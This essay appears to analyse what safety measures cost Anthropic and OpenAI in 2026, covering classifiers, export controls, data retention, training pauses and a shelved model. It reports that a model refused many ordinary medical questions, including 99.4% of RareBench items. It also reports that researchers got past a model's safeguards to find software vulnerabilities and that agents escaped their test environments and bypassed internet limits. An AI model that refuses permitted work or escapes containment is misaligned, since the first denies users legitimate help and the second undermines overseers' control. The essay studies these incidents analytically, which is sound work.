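Most users rarely saw a fallback. Anthropic reported at launch that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions. That figure is hard to compare with the 2025 figures, which are shares of requests. If every session had 20 requests and flags fell on them at random, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of requests, roughly seven times the rate estimated for Sonnet 4.5. But flags cluster in particular subjects, as they did in 2025, so they don't fall at random.

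*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* shows how unevenly the costs were spread. Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) gave four models 6,845 questions from eight medical and biological tests and counted refusals separately from wrong answers. Fable 5 refused 1,945 questions, all of them on six of the eight tests.

| Test | Questions | Fable 5's refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
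| RareBench (diagnosing rare diseases) | 1,122 | 99.4% |
| PathVQA (images of tissue) | 171 | 41.5% |
| PubMedQA (research abstracts) | 1,000 | 20.0% |
| MedQA (medical licensing exam) | 1,273 | 17.4% |
| MedXpertQA (specialist exams, text) | 2,450 | 12.4% |
| MedXpertQA (specialist exams, images) | 400 | 8.0% |

On the text tests, the other three models (two older Claude models and GPT-5) refused at most 0.4% of questions. Many of the questions Fable 5 refused were ordinary medicine. On MedQA, 92% of its refusals were on preclinical questions, about subjects such as anatomy and pharmacology, that every medical student has to answer. When the RareBench prompt was reworded so that it no longer described the model as an assistant to a specialist physician, Fable 5 still refused 1,011 of the 1,115 cases it had refused before.

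These rates overstate what most users lost. In the experiment, a refused question got no answer from any model. According to *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*, developers can set Fable 5 either to refuse or to hand the question to Opus 4.8, so the researchers had probably left the handover off. With it on, a user would usually have received an answer. Opus 4.8 refused none of the RareBench cases, and its first guess was correct in 27.4% of them. On MedQA, Opus 4.8 was right 95.0% of the time and Fable 5 was right on 96.6% of the questions it answered, so a medical student whose question went to Opus 4.8 lost very little.

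The experiment has other limits. The researchers asked each question once, so they couldn't tell whether Fable 5 would refuse it consistently. They also had no access to the system's internal workings, so they couldn't confirm that the biology classifier caused the refusals. One of their explanations rests on a mislabelled result. They report that the refusal rate on RareBench varied from 48.8% to 99.7% between groups of cases under the original prompt, but the refusals implied by those rates total 1,011, which is the number under the reworded prompt. Fable 5 refused nearly everything under the original prompt, so the variation shows which refusals rewording could reverse.

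Anthropic loosened the filters on 7 August. It had rewritten the rules for what the classifier should block, with advice from outside experts, and then retrained the classifier. In its own tests, the update cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. By then Fable 5 had been on sale for only about 40 days, because the government had kept it off the market for part of the summer. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* describes users' sessions stopping during harmless work.

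Specialists still bore most of the burden. Questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design continued to go to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. In September it set up an access programme with the US government for scientists who need its newer Mythos 5.1's advanced biology abilities, but enrolment had not yet opened, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*.

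Anthropic didn't apply its biology filters everywhere, though. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which draws on the company's August risk report, reports that the filters were off for those chats for eleven months. This may have done little harm, since the users were contractors rather than the general public.

### Who took Fable 5 off the market?

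US export controls forced Anthropic to take Fable 5 offline from 12 June to 1 July. The Commerce Department imposed the controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). The order took effect immediately and barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own non-citizen staff, from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

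The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) plays down the finding, reporting that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model the company tested could write the same exploit code.

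Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, resisted the administration's requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. The suspension therefore can't count as a cost that Anthropic willingly accepted for safety. It isn't good evidence that the company was unwilling to accept such costs either, because Anthropic thought the danger was minor and might still have withdrawn a model over a risk it considered serious.

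Anthropic did accept some costs to get the model back. It trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but flags more harmless requests during routine coding. It also promised government testers earlier access to its models, staff to work with them, and significant computing power for their research. The company might have offered some of this anyway, but it made the offer as the government was lifting the controls.

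### Customers and the data-retention rule

The 30-day retention rule is a better test of how Anthropic responds when a safeguard threatens its sales. It applied to businesses that had arranged for Anthropic to keep none of their data. Consumers saw no change, because Anthropic already stored their conversations. The company wanted the records because an attacker can spread a cyberattack across many sessions and accounts that each look harmless alone, or can use a password stolen from a legitimate customer.

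Many businesses couldn't accept the rule, even though they understood the reason for it. A company that adds a supplier with access to its data may have to notify its own customers and change their contracts. Confidentiality rules also limit who may see legal advice or reports on drug safety, so a bank or hospital may not be able to let Anthropic's staff review a flagged conversation. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models, and that Microsoft had restricted internal use of them.

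Anthropic said in its August risk report that the commercial risk was greatest "if competitors do not follow" (quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026). OpenAI did not follow, and its rival system was meant to detect suspicious patterns without giving OpenAI staff access to customers' prompts or answers.

In September, Anthropic offered its own alternative, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Businesses can keep the records in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Automated systems search the records for signs of misuse and alert the customer, whose staff decide what to do. Anthropic doesn't charge for this, though the customer pays its cloud provider for storage. If the system works as described, it keeps much of the protection at a lower cost to both sides. Its main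 weakness is that it relies on the customer to act on a warning. That helps when a thief is using the customer's account, but not when the customer is misusing the model.

The new system was not ready when Anthropic announced it. Until it is, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, with no data retained. Anthropic had called retention essential in the risk report on 14 August, but waived it for these customers less than three weeks later. So Anthropic bore the cost of retention for nearly three months, but accepted a temporary gap in the safeguard after customers objected and a competitor offered something easier.

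Anthropic also relented on a smaller matter. Fable 5 launched with hidden limits on requests about building advanced AI, so users could get worse answers without knowing it. After an outcry, Anthropic kept the limits but apologised and said it would make them visible, as Willison (2026) noted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* two days after the launch.

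### OpenAI's limits, pauses and shelved release

OpenAI made its largest concessions in 2026 after incidents in which its agents escaped the limits of their test environments. The first major one came while it was preparing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and that it had paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). As in 2025, OpenAI acted before it had settled whether its model had crossed the threshold. But this threshold was Critical instead of High, so the limits also applied to OpenAI's own development work.

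OpenAI confirmed the Critical designation on 1 September and started releasing Astra two days later. The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests, and only a small group of testers can use Astra's full cybersecurity abilities, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Security firms are likely to pay well for those abilities, so OpenAI probably gave up more valuable business than it did when it limited answers on biology. But most customers buy Astra for other work and would hardly notice the restriction.

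The company also stopped some of its training. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI describes a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares models for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Axios reported that when OpenAI announced the pause, Anthropic saw no current need to do the same. But Anthropic had its own incidents that summer. TechSpot reports that it temporarily stopped outside cybersecurity tests and restarted them with more containment and monitoring. In an August post, Anthropic said it had also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

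If OpenAI's August pause delayed Astra by the full two weeks, the cost can be estimated the same way as for Mythos. The Business Times put OpenAI's annual revenue run rate at just over $40 billion that month, or about $770 million a week. If Astra raised sales by 20% and half of that was profit, two weeks would have cost OpenAI about $150 million. The pause might have caused no delay if other preparations were taking longer.

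OpenAI went further in late September, after another containment failure, announcing that it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press reported that training would resume only once OpenAI was confident in its additional safeguards. A few days later Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

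When OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, it shelved a finished or nearly finished model, which no company is known to have done in 2025. But the model's failure to stay within its instructions also made it a worse product for customers who give agents access to company systems, so a developer with no interest in preventing catastrophes might have withheld it too. OpenAI could also keep selling GPT-6 Astra, so it lost only the additional sales the newer model would have brought.

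### Which cases test the 2025 decisions?

In the 2025 activations, the developer acted before any known harm from the model and without an order from an outside authority. A later case is comparable if it shares both features. The table compares the 2026 cases as of early October.

| Case | Main cost | Trigger | Duration | When or why the developer acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Mythos Preview restricted | General sales of its best model | Cyber abilities without adequate safeguards | April to 9 June | Before harm |
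| Anthropic: Fable 5 biology filters | Worse service for biologists and doctors | Tests showing significant help to attackers | Broad filter until 7 August; narrower one since | Before harm |
| Anthropic: Fable 5 suspended | All sales of the model | US export controls | 12 June to 1 July | Outside pressure |
| Anthropic: extra cyber classifier | More false positives in coding | Amazon's finding and the export controls | From 1 July; later improved | Outside pressure |
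| Anthropic: data retention | Sales to regulated businesses | Attacks spread over many sessions | From 9 June; waived for eligible customers in September | Began as a precaution; eased under customer pressure |
| Anthropic: tests and some training paused | Research time | Incidents during testing | Several weeks | After an incident |
| OpenAI: Astra's cyber limits | Sales of advanced security functions | Critical threshold | Since 3 September | Before release, but after an incident |
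| OpenAI: August training pauses | Development time | Incidents and possible Critical capability | Two weeks; largest run held until 28 August | After an incident |
| OpenAI: September pause | Training and tool use by its best models | Another containment failure | No end date given | After an incident |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | Sales from a new model | Failed internal tests | No new date given | Before release, but after incidents |

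Fable 5's biology filters most resemble the 2025 activations. They cover the same subject with the same kind of technology, and Anthropic chose them before any known harm. They were also much broader, so they support the prediction that a developer who accepted one set of classifiers would accept another that burdened its users more. But they can't show whether Anthropic would accept a delay, because Anthropic chose the filters to avoid a delay.

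Mythos Preview is a better test of that. Anthropic kept a valuable model from most customers when its policy no longer clearly required it to, and before any reported attack with the model. How strongly this suggests commitment depends on how many uncommitted developers would have done the same. In the earlier Bayesian example, a developer that had activated a cheap tier had a 54% probability of being committed. Suppose 80% of committed developers would have held Mythos back, and 40% of uncommitted ones would have too, because they were short of computing power or feared being blamed for an attack. The probability of commitment would then rise to 70%. If 70% of uncommitted developers would have held it back, the probability would rise only to 57%.

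OpenAI's cyber limits on Astra also resemble its 2025 decisions, since it acted while the evidence was uncertain and then withheld a type of answer. But by August its agents had already caused harm and it had to reassure customers and governments, which gave it strong reasons to show restraint whatever its earlier intentions. The training pauses show that OpenAI would accept a substantial setback after something had gone wrong, but they don't show whether it would accept one as large because of a worrying test alone.

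The retention rule is the only case in which Anthropic changed its mind about a safeguard's burden while bearing it. Nobody outside the company could see in 2025 what would have made it weaken ASL-3, but in 2026 it softened a safeguard it considered essential when large customers couldn't use its best models and a competitor announced a more convenient system.

### Did higher revenue make the costs easier to bear?

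Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $3 billion in May 2025 to more than $65 billion in July 2026, which made fixed costs much easier to bear. The $60 million in the high estimate for building the ASL-3 safeguards was 2% of annualized revenue in May 2025, but less than 0.1% in July 2026.

Delays did not get cheaper in the same way, because the sales at stake grow with the company. If D is the length of a delay in days, u the share of revenue that depends on the new model, and m the share of that revenue that is profit, the cost as a share of a year's revenue is

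(D / 365) × u × m

Revenue doesn't appear in the formula, so with u at 20% and m at 50%, a two-week delay costs about 0.4% of a year's revenue whatever that revenue is. That is $12 million at the 2025 rate and $250 million at the 2026 rate. The cost of running classifiers also grows with use, unless engineers make them more efficient.

A larger company may still find the same percentage easier to bear, because it can borrow more and is less likely to fail after one bad quarter. But it also has more to lose. Anthropic, valued at about $965 billion in its latest funding round, was preparing to go public in 2026 and racing OpenAI to do so. Investors who pay that much expect fast growth, which a long delay could slow. A shortage of computing power probably did more than high revenue to make it easier for Anthropic to withhold Mythos.

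The order of events also counts against revenue as the main explanation. Anthropic held Mythos back in April, then waived data retention for its regulated customers in September, when its revenue was far higher. In between, OpenAI announced a rival system and customers showed that they would object. OpenAI's revenue had been growing all year, but its broadest pause came days after a containment failure.
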